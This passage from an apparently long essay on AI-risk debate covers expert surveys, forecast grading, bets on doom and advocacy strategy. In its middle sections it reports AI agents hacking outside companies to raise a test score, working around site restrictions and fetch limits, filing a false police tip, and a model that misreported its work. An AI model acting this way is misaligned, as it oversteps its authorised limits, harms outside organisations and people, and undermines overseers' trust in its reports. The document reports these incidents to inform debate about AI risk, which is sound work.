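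The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about alignment. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and took the risks seriously.

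Field also tested whether different arguments would change the experts' minds. Each expert read either a summary of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed the experts' views. Similarly, none of the ten self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimate.

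The experts found Russell's text the most convincing, which may mean they prefer a sober argument to a dramatic one. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

### Complaints from safety researchers

*Big Picture AI Safety*, from the research organisation FAR AI, describes interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked what mistakes their movement had made, four said that some people pushed views that were too extreme or weird, such as Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster. But David Krueger thought researchers were too afraid of phrases like "AI might take over", which get attention and state the concern clearly.

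More of the experts criticised the movement's methods. Nine thought it relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly Yudkowsky's and those in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Eight called the movement too insular. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work, pointing out that nobody had highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. But he thought all the best work was now empirical.

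Four of the experts also said that people in the field defer too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Such deference would be a better reason to distrust the field than anyone's embarrassing language, because an error in a shared premise can mislead all the researchers who rely on it.

The interviews are a rough guide to opinion in the field. The experts interviewed all accepted to some degree that AI was an existential risk, and they were guessing about what puts other people off. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism of it.

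In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) see three dangers in equating AI safety with preventing extinction. Researchers who work on safety for other reasons may feel excluded, the public may think the field studies nothing else, and people who doubt the extinction forecasts may resist safety measures in general.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to show how varied the field is. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a system fail, and only a few discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still think existential risk deserves study.

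Their review supports the claim that safety research is broad, but it does not show that anyone has avoided the field because of talk about extinction. The breadth also partly reflects how they searched. They looked for words such as "safe" and "robust", and they left out online forums such as LessWrong, where safety researchers publish much of their work. They acknowledge that including the forums and unpublished papers might have changed their findings.

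### What people at the leading companies did in 2026

People who build the most powerful AI systems have publicly called for caution despite dramatic claims about AI risk. On 28 July 2026, employees of the companies that build these systems published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its website listed 1,171 signatories at one point, and Nolan (2026) reported a higher number the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi.

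The signatories warned that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. Society might need time to respond, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

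The statement calls for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now, and it does not mention extinction or give a probability. People with quite different views could sign it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that coordination might become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

A recent incident may have persuaded some AI researchers more than any forecast did. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had revealed the Hugging Face attack a week before the article, and Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause training.

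At least a thousand people in the industry were willing to sign a warning about losing control of AI, despite years of jokes about doomers. They are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and the count does not show how many of their colleagues disagreed. A sceptic could also argue that a coordinated slowdown would suit companies that are already ahead.

Two months later, OpenAI acted on alignment test results by scrapping the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on these tests.

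Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within authorised tasks and one of how it reported what it had done. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release it anyway. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, says that people expected a major improvement, especially in work without human help.

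OpenAI's decision to cancel the release was stronger evidence that it took alignment tests seriously than a survey answer or a signature could be. The decision came about three weeks after Coxon's post, so public pressure may have contributed. If it did, a loud claim helped careful measurements have an effect.

### Findings, label or company kept

Dietterich, van Erven and Recht all criticised forecasts or survey questions, and none disputed the result of an alignment experiment. Most researchers also seem to take the underlying problem seriously when someone explains it calmly. When the AI Impacts survey presented Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. On another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher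 priority, though the survey defined that research broadly enough to include making models easier to interpret.

Respondents to the same survey showed less respect for people who worry about AI. About 55% of those asked thought people's concerns about AI's future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Respondents also did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. A researcher can reach that judgement by comparing the problems, without being put off by anyone's rhetoric.

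Distrust of alignment researchers because of who their associates are is harder to measure. The critics of AI Impacts' funding clearly felt it, but only a few of them spoke to a journalist, which is too few to show how common it is. Scientists cite innocent work less after a fraud in the same field, so AI researchers may also avoid alignment papers because of who else works on the subject. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing how reviewers rate the same alignment paper with and without an opening paragraph about extinction.

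The label "doomer" probably does some harm itself, since Dietterich used it to explain his refusal. Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* also thought that jargon such as "p(doom)" made their field sound like a cult. Researchers readily choose caution when a question leaves such language out. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 475 members of AAAI, the association Dietterich once led, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks. Given a choice between pursuing AGI directly and designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, 77% prioritized the latter.

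## Have the loudest AI claims failed the way Ehrlich's did?

Mostly they have not, although nobody has yet been able to test the most frightening ones. Bold forecasts of AI capabilities have often come true, some late and some early. Warnings that AI systems would break rules to finish tasks have also come true, so far with limited harm. No AI catastrophe has happened, and most people who warn of one have given no date or one still in the future.

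Ehrlich was right that the world's population would keep growing fast, but wrong that mass famine would follow. Someone could likewise be right about how fast AI improves and wrong that it will end in disaster, so correct predictions about AI progress are weaker evidence for the predictions of disaster than they seem.

### What AI would be able to do

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI launched in July 2025, when the best AI model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026). This rise shows how fast AI improved, but it supports only the forecasters who expected it.

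Few people expected AI progress this fast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also expected too little. The main exception was the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading "six months" from one of them as six to 18 months. He has a stake in this result, because readers accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But he also faults himself for expecting too little progress by the end of 2026.

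AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering picture. By August, the site had settled five of its 12 predictions. It found that only one had come true, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and three forecasts for 2025: Elon Musk's that an AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce.

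Five predictions are too few to conclude much from, and the site deliberately looks for the loudest ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd was interested in how far off people were. The four misses were all claims that AI would become clever or useful sooner than it did, not warnings of disaster, and three came from people who sell AI.

### Grading *AI 2027*

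Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and filled their scenario with details that people could check. Two of the team later did so. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. Some of the predictions for 2025 did much better than others:

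| Prediction | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date by which OpenAI would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The bug-fixing score was a clear miss. It started at 72%, so it made only about a fifth of the expected rise:

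(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) ≈ 0.19

Lifland and Kokotajlo also admitted that a graph they had published with the scenario contained an error. The graph showed the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. This length had grown at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve and 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both comparisons, although people who grade their own forecasts can easily pick the more favorable one, and they published a spreadsheet of their results.

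Their forecasts have since moved earlier. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance that AI would fully automate coding by late 2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model.

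All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), named after one expert's admission, reports similar changes by other forecasters. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

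These forecasts are new and could fail. Lifland and colleagues relied heavily on METR's estimate, which was so rough that a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR either. Still, people whom critics had accused of exaggerating found that they had recently been too cautious. Their predicted dates have also moved both earlier and later, whereas the dates in the climate forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected kept moving later.

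### Rules broken on real websites

People who worry about AI have long warned that a system trained to finish tasks might finish them in ways nobody wanted. In 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues listed cheating on rewards and harmful side effects among the problems to expect as AI improved. Researchers have since found behaviour of this kind in laboratory experiments such as the one on o3, but sceptics could reply that the researchers set up the situations themselves.

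Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude models on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that they should not have sent. They also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

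In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website in July, indicating it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

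Earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

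Neither four cases in 481 million nor 9 in 43 is a rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of its transcripts for closer review, mostly by looking for signs of internet access, so in most of the rest the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. The UK institute gave a model a hacking task and live internet access, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off.

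These incidents support the forecast that capable AI systems will sometimes break rules to finish a task. They are weaker evidence for the claim by Yudkowsky and Soares that AI systems will develop goals of their own and pursue them against humanity, since Claude seems to have been trying to do what people had asked. Misbehaviour does not rise steadily with ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled, did worse than its predecessor at staying within authorised tasks.

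### From better AI to catastrophe

Faster progress makes superintelligence more likely, but that is only one step in the argument for catastrophe. Bentham's Bulldog, whose estimate came to 2.6%, already gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents. Raising this to 100% hardly changes the total:

1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.029

Fast progress could matter more by leaving researchers too little time. If haste doubled the chance that better alignment methods fail, the total would double too. Someone can be good at predicting test scores without knowing whether haste would do that, which is a question about alignment.

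Humanity's survival so far is not much of a test either. Suppose someone is undecided between two views, one that gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade, close to Hubinger's figure, and one that gives 0.1%. If people are still alive ten years from now, the probability that the 10% view was right should fall only from 50% to 47%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

If the first view had instead given a 90% chance of extinction, the same ten years would cut its probability to 9%:

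0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Ehrlich said the famines of the 1970s were unavoidable, so a single decade was enough to refute him. Most AI warnings are harder to refute. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim, and neither it nor the 2023 statement on extinction gives a date. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, which could not be proven false before 2043.

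### The "crying wolf" charge

In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". On the same panel, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

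Guo's examples are weak. Some Victorian doctors thought that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear overhead electric wires after several fatal accidents, but little suggests that experts expected either technology to end the world. In 2008 some people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists had strong evidence against this and said so. AI researchers have no such consensus, as the AI Impacts survey showed.

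The usual reply to Roose is that few advocates ever said existing models would end the world. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development did not predict a catastrophe by any date. Neither did Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that year, although it called for much harsher measures. People can want regulation as a precaution without expecting disaster soon, but critics often treat the demand as a prediction. Critics also cite OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay the full release of GPT-2, which OpenAI made because it was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction.

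One advocate who answered the charge asked Twitter users for specific warnings that had already failed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, though, and many of them probably sympathised with the advocate. There are at least two examples:

- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky wrote that powerful nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and would wipe out humanity by default. He has since disowned his writing from those years.
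- In 2014 Elon Musk wrote that something seriously dangerous might happen with AI within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024. "Seriously dangerous" is too vague to score exactly, but nothing had happened by then that would clearly justify the warning.

Yudkowsky's error matters more, even though it was not about AI. He is now best known for predicting extinction from AI, but he had already predicted it from another technology. That is some reason to discount his judgement about extinction, though less than if he had made the earlier forecast recently.

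Some proposals also set the threshold for danger too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, suggested strict rules for models whose training took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released Llama 2 70B, which was above the lower limit, without any catastrophe. The proposal was a precaution, not a failed prediction, but people who remember it may take the next proposed limit less seriously.

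The known failures of AI warnings are few compared with Ehrlich's series of dated predictions. There may be others, because nobody seems to have checked systematically. The advocate who had searched for examples conceded that critics will be right to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared by about 2035.

### When the moderates were wrong

Yudkowsky counters that people with a reputation for moderation made worse mistakes by expecting AI to arrive slowly. His main example is "biological anchors", a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that could transform the world. She then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about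 2040.

Some readers had thought 2050 absurdly early for transformative AI, but even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. Cotra gave a wide range of dates and never said people could count on having until 2040. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, that will count against her forecast without strictly refuting it.

Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's report in 2021, so he was not relying only on hindsight. However, he declined to name a year of his own, saying only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He may turn out to be right about the direction of Cotra's error, but he gave others very little to score. His critics think it unfair for him to mock clear forecasts without making one himself.

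His other example is partly a straw man. Joseph Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, had multiplied the probabilities of several steps and reached about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070. Yudkowsky said that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build AI agents. Carlsmith's 80% was for the narrower claim that people would have strong incentives to build highly capable agents that make plans and understand their situation.

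People who dismissed the whole subject made a larger error. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews complained in *Vox* that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from helping the poor. He now says he was wrong not to take the technology seriously. Mainstream institutions had not been preparing for AI, he says, and he mistook their silence for evidence that there was nothing to prepare for. His admission is about the importance of AI, and one can agree with it while still doubting that AI will cause extinction.

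### How to bet on the end of the world

Simon and Ehrlich could settle their 1980 bet on metal prices because both expected to be alive in 1990, whoever won. An ordinary bet on extinction does not work because a pessimist who is right will not be alive to collect, so even one who is certain of extinction can only lose money by betting.

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan, the economist who had commented on Ehrlich's second offer, avoided this problem in a bet by having the sceptic pay first. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend before the disaster he expects. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

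In effect, Yudkowsky took out a 13-year loan that he need not repay if the world ends. Let *p* be the probability that it ends in time, and *r* the yearly interest rate, after inflation, at which he could otherwise have borrowed. The bet breaks even for him when:

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*)

| Interest rate after inflation | Probability of doom at which he breaks even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
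| 2% | 35% |
| 5% | 6% |

At about 5.5% interest, $100 doubles in 13 years, so someone who would have borrowed at that rate anyway could accept the bet without expecting any disaster. Such a bet therefore reveals much less about a person's p(doom) than the two-to-one payment suggests.

Paying in advance also shifts the risk of not being paid to Caplan, who has to trust Yudkowsky to pay in 2030. The climate scientist James Annan, for example, won a $10,000 bet against two Russian solar physicists who had expected the world to cool, and they never paid him. The risk grows with the stakes, since a pessimist who really expects the world to end has little reason to save for repayment.

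If nobody has built a superintelligence by 2030, Caplan will win his bet with Yudkowsky, but the result won't test the conditional claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make.

### Predictions that people could score sooner

Bets on what AI will be able to do avoid these difficulties. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet four AI experts that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won £1,250 in 1978. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, so the experts were right about what computers would be able to do but expected it much too early.

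In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) discuss three quantities that could be used in the same way. The first is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, but they admit it is unclear how long the tasks would have to be before AI could replace human programmers. The second is the revenue of AI companies. The third, which they prefer, is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. They estimate how long the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double and project it forward. In an invented example where engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI and the gain doubles every six months, they would work 2 times as fast as without AI in six months and 3 times as fast in a year.

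All three quantities measure capability, and an optimist about alignment might predict the same values as a pessimist. Betting on them would not test the real disagreement, which was also the problem with the trends that Ehrlich and Schneider offered Simon in 1995. It would be better to bet on misbehaviour, such as how often next year's models will go beyond their authorised target in OpenAI's test, or how many of 43 runs will go wrong if the UK institute repeats its test under the same conditions. Someone who thinks alignment is getting easier should expect both numbers to fall.

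Such a bet would also be flawed, since a model might behave well only because it recognised the test. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that success with today's models proves little about a superintelligence, so they would have to say beforehand which results, if any, would change their minds. Optimists would have to do the same for bad results.

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues will soon be tested. Their main expectation will have been wrong if no AI can replace the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, unless there has been a substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who wants to bet against them would first need to agree with them on what counts as such a slowdown.

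## What can careful researchers do about loud allies?

Researchers who study AI risk cannot stop others from exaggerating it, but they can decide how closely to work with campaigners, how plainly to state their own fears, and whether to criticise an ally in public. People in the field disagree about these choices, mostly arguing from anecdotes and the history of other movements. The evidence is better on two smaller questions. Scientists seem to lose little trust by giving a numerical range with a result or by recommending a policy, unless the policy is controversial.

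### Keeping research apart from campaigning

In 2023 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described two ways the AI safety community might develop. In one, it becomes the group that knows most about advanced AI models. Talented researchers join because the best conversations happen there, and governments can recruit competent people from the community when the public demands regulation. In the other, it becomes like the environmental movement, reaching more people but driving away machine learning researchers. Someone had already called a friend of Ngo's "worse than Hitler". In this second scenario, campaigners exaggerate the risks of existing models to win support, and they obstruct useful alignment research as some environmentalists obstructed nuclear power.

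Ngo admitted that he had caricatured both futures, and he did not ask people to stop campaigning. One critic replied that the expert community might instead make too little progress, or speed up the AI race by attracting talent to it, while the popular movement might win laws and vast investment, as climate activists did for clean energy. Ngo answered that money helps less with alignment than with clean energy, because progress is harder to measure. Neither had data on whether campaigning drives researchers away.

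Anton Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), urged policy organisations and funders to keep out of popular campaigning. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so he expects protests to shape what politicians think "AI safety" means, and opponents to use every blunder by a protester against the experts. He accepts that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he thinks that is very unlikely here, partly because the same donors may fund both.

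Leicht also fears that organised campaigns would make real public concern look fake. In 2025, 99 US senators voted down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, and he thinks they did so because they believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had stirred it up beforehand, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed it as astroturfing, a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. He adds that a mass movement cannot easily change its demands when the technology changes. He prefers small organisations with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth group that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

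If researchers stay out of politics, other people will still take part. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, makes this objection in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). He expects Congress to act on AI one way or another, and he thinks the groups that take part will shape the result. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Leicht conceded to Transformer that insiders and the rest of the world understand AI very differently, and that he had no solution.

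The events of September 2026 exposed another weakness in Leicht's plan. The claims that spread furthest that month came from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who were researchers at Anthropic, not protesters. Avoiding rallies would not have distanced their colleagues from what they wrote.

### Working as a moderate

Buck Shlegeris, who works on safety measures that AI companies could adopt cheaply, defends this kind of work partly because of how it affects his own thinking. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he contrasts "moderates" like himself with "radicals" who campaign for costly restrictions on AI. He spends much of his time trying to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI and notice when he bluffs. These staff keep listening when he adds caveats, and he expects to learn from them. Radicals mostly address people who know little about the subject and whose attention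 they have to grab. He thinks this makes many radicals careless, though he says it doesn't prove that moderates have the right strategy.

Several people replied to Shlegeris that moderates may look more accurate only because they ask easier questions. Working out which cheap precaution a company might accept is easier than working out how the world should govern superintelligence. One commenter compared this to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Another described how technical experts can find one unproven detail in a broad argument, conclude that the speaker is ignorant, and never return to the broad question. People are also slow to see harm in what their friends do, and Shlegeris agrees that moderates can become too friendly to AI companies.

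Yudkowsky objected that moderates tend to believe whatever sounds reasonable, and he cited forecasts that AI would arrive slowly. Another commenter pointed out that he was attacking moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had mainly defended moderate strategies. Someone can favor moderate strategies without holding moderate beliefs. Shlegeris himself has put the chance of an AI disaster at perhaps 20%, and he still spends his time arguing for small improvements.

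His evidence is his own experience and his impression of other people. When someone asked for concrete successes, the main answer was that AI companies now study "AI control", meaning ways to limit the harm a misaligned model could do. That suggests the work has had influence, but it doesn't show that moderates think more accurately. Comparing the two groups' past forecasts would test that better.

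### Saying the alarming thing plainly

Nate Soares gives very different advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks many people who fear extinction are ashamed to say so, and that listeners notice. He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest warning from any guest was that AI might help Iran obtain nuclear material. The official replied that they worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could begin within three years.

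Soares's main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment on the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. But Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. People who agree to endorse a book are not typical of its audience, and Soares was asking readers to pre-order it.

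Soares also discusses SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too timid. He asks why the people who wrote it would request annual reports if they really expected everyone to die. He suspects politicians noticed the mismatch and took the bill for an attempt to protect big companies from competition. He admits that he and his friend each read the veto as support for what they already believed.

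In a footnote, Soares says that by courage he means what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that apparent arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can therefore follow his advice by saying 3%, without repeating an ally's 99%. His advice does count against hiding a serious fear behind talk of ordinary product quality, and a critic could later expose that concealment.

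His suggestion that people treat the threat as obvious is riskier. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave extinction or a similar disaster a 5% chance, so many well-informed listeners will not find near-certain doom obvious. A speaker who treats it as obvious may seem unaware of the objections.

### Radicals and moderates side by side

Perhaps the field needs both careful and loud advocates. simeon c, who commented on Ngo's scenarios, guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement, and welcomed a similar movement about AI so long as moderates and serious debate survived alongside it. tlevin, who writes about AI policy, worries that people who support radical proposals make their allies look unreasonable. He thinks the most effective groups in Washington collect small wins, each of which makes the next request smaller. Neither claimed to know of much systematic evidence.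 In the experiments on protest groups, radicals rarely reduced support for moderates, but people can support a group without believing its claims.

Simon Lermen worries that moderates can also harm their more radical allies. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he imagines explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure and some want to leave. A third, moderate group proposes putting on helmets and continuing slowly, which makes leaving look like an extreme option. Then a large rock falls. It might have persuaded everyone to turn back, but the moderates use it to persuade the treasure seekers to wear helmets.

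In one of the protest experiments, a violent anti-fracking group similarly looked worse beside a peaceful one. But that result concerned violence, and nobody seems to have tested whether a modest AI policy makes a strict one look extreme. Lermen's story also assumes that the explorers could have agreed to leave, and if they were going deeper anyway, the helmets might have saved some of them.

Researchers can reduce this danger by saying what a safety measure doesn't cover. For example, someone who designs a test for cheating on coding tasks can add that a model might pass it and still be unsafe. Researchers also need to be sincere when they disagree with campaigners. If they privately agree and only pretend to be more moderate, they mislead everyone who believes them.

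### Heninger's advice

In advice published by AI Impacts, Heninger draws lessons for other movements from his history of how environmentalism became partisan. He mainly recommends seeking allies in both parties, and continuing to seek them after one party has lost interest. He suggests that Al Gore might have made his 2006 climate documentary less divisive by working with a sympathetic Republican such as John McCain. He also warns against mission creep, in which a group takes up its allies' other causes. Fewer people agree with environmentalists about the environment, abortion and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict than about the environment alone.

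Some campaigners want to do the opposite. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public, told Transformer that the movement should run "full speed ahead" towards people worried about their children or about data centres. He has a point. Americans who compared messages about AI ranked extinction last as a reason to act, so a campaign that talks only about extinction may stay small. Researchers face less of a dilemma, because they don't need a coalition to measure how often a model breaks its promises.

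Heninger also advises keeping facts separate from policy demands. Combining them may work for a while, but people who dislike the demand may reject the facts too. He cautions against learning too much from a single movement, and a critic of his history doubts that environmentalists' choices caused the partisan split. The advice about facts and demands doesn't depend on that history alone, because researchers have run experiments on how people react to scientists who recommend policies.

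### What admitting uncertainty costs

Heninger tells activists they can safely express uncertainty to the public in numbers. He relies on *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. They all then rated how much they trusted the number and the report's writers.

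| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across all four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no clear effect on trust in the source. A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. The results were similar for migration figures, and people's opinions about immigration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

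The team then tested 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They considered the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone did, but they did not trust it, or the statisticians, noticeably less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, reported similar results from 10,519 people who read about COVID-19. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source.

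Someone who mistook an estimate for an exact count should trust it a little less after seeing the range, so a small loss of trust in the number does not mean the communication failed.

These experiments used official statistics about the past or present, and van der Bles and colleagues distinguish that kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about the future. The experiments' results apply fairly well to a laboratory measurement but much less well to a p(doom). The forecast that put the chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 has an upper limit more than 1,600 times its lower one. Readers might conclude from such a range, partly correctly, that the forecaster knows almost nothing.

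### What advocacy costs

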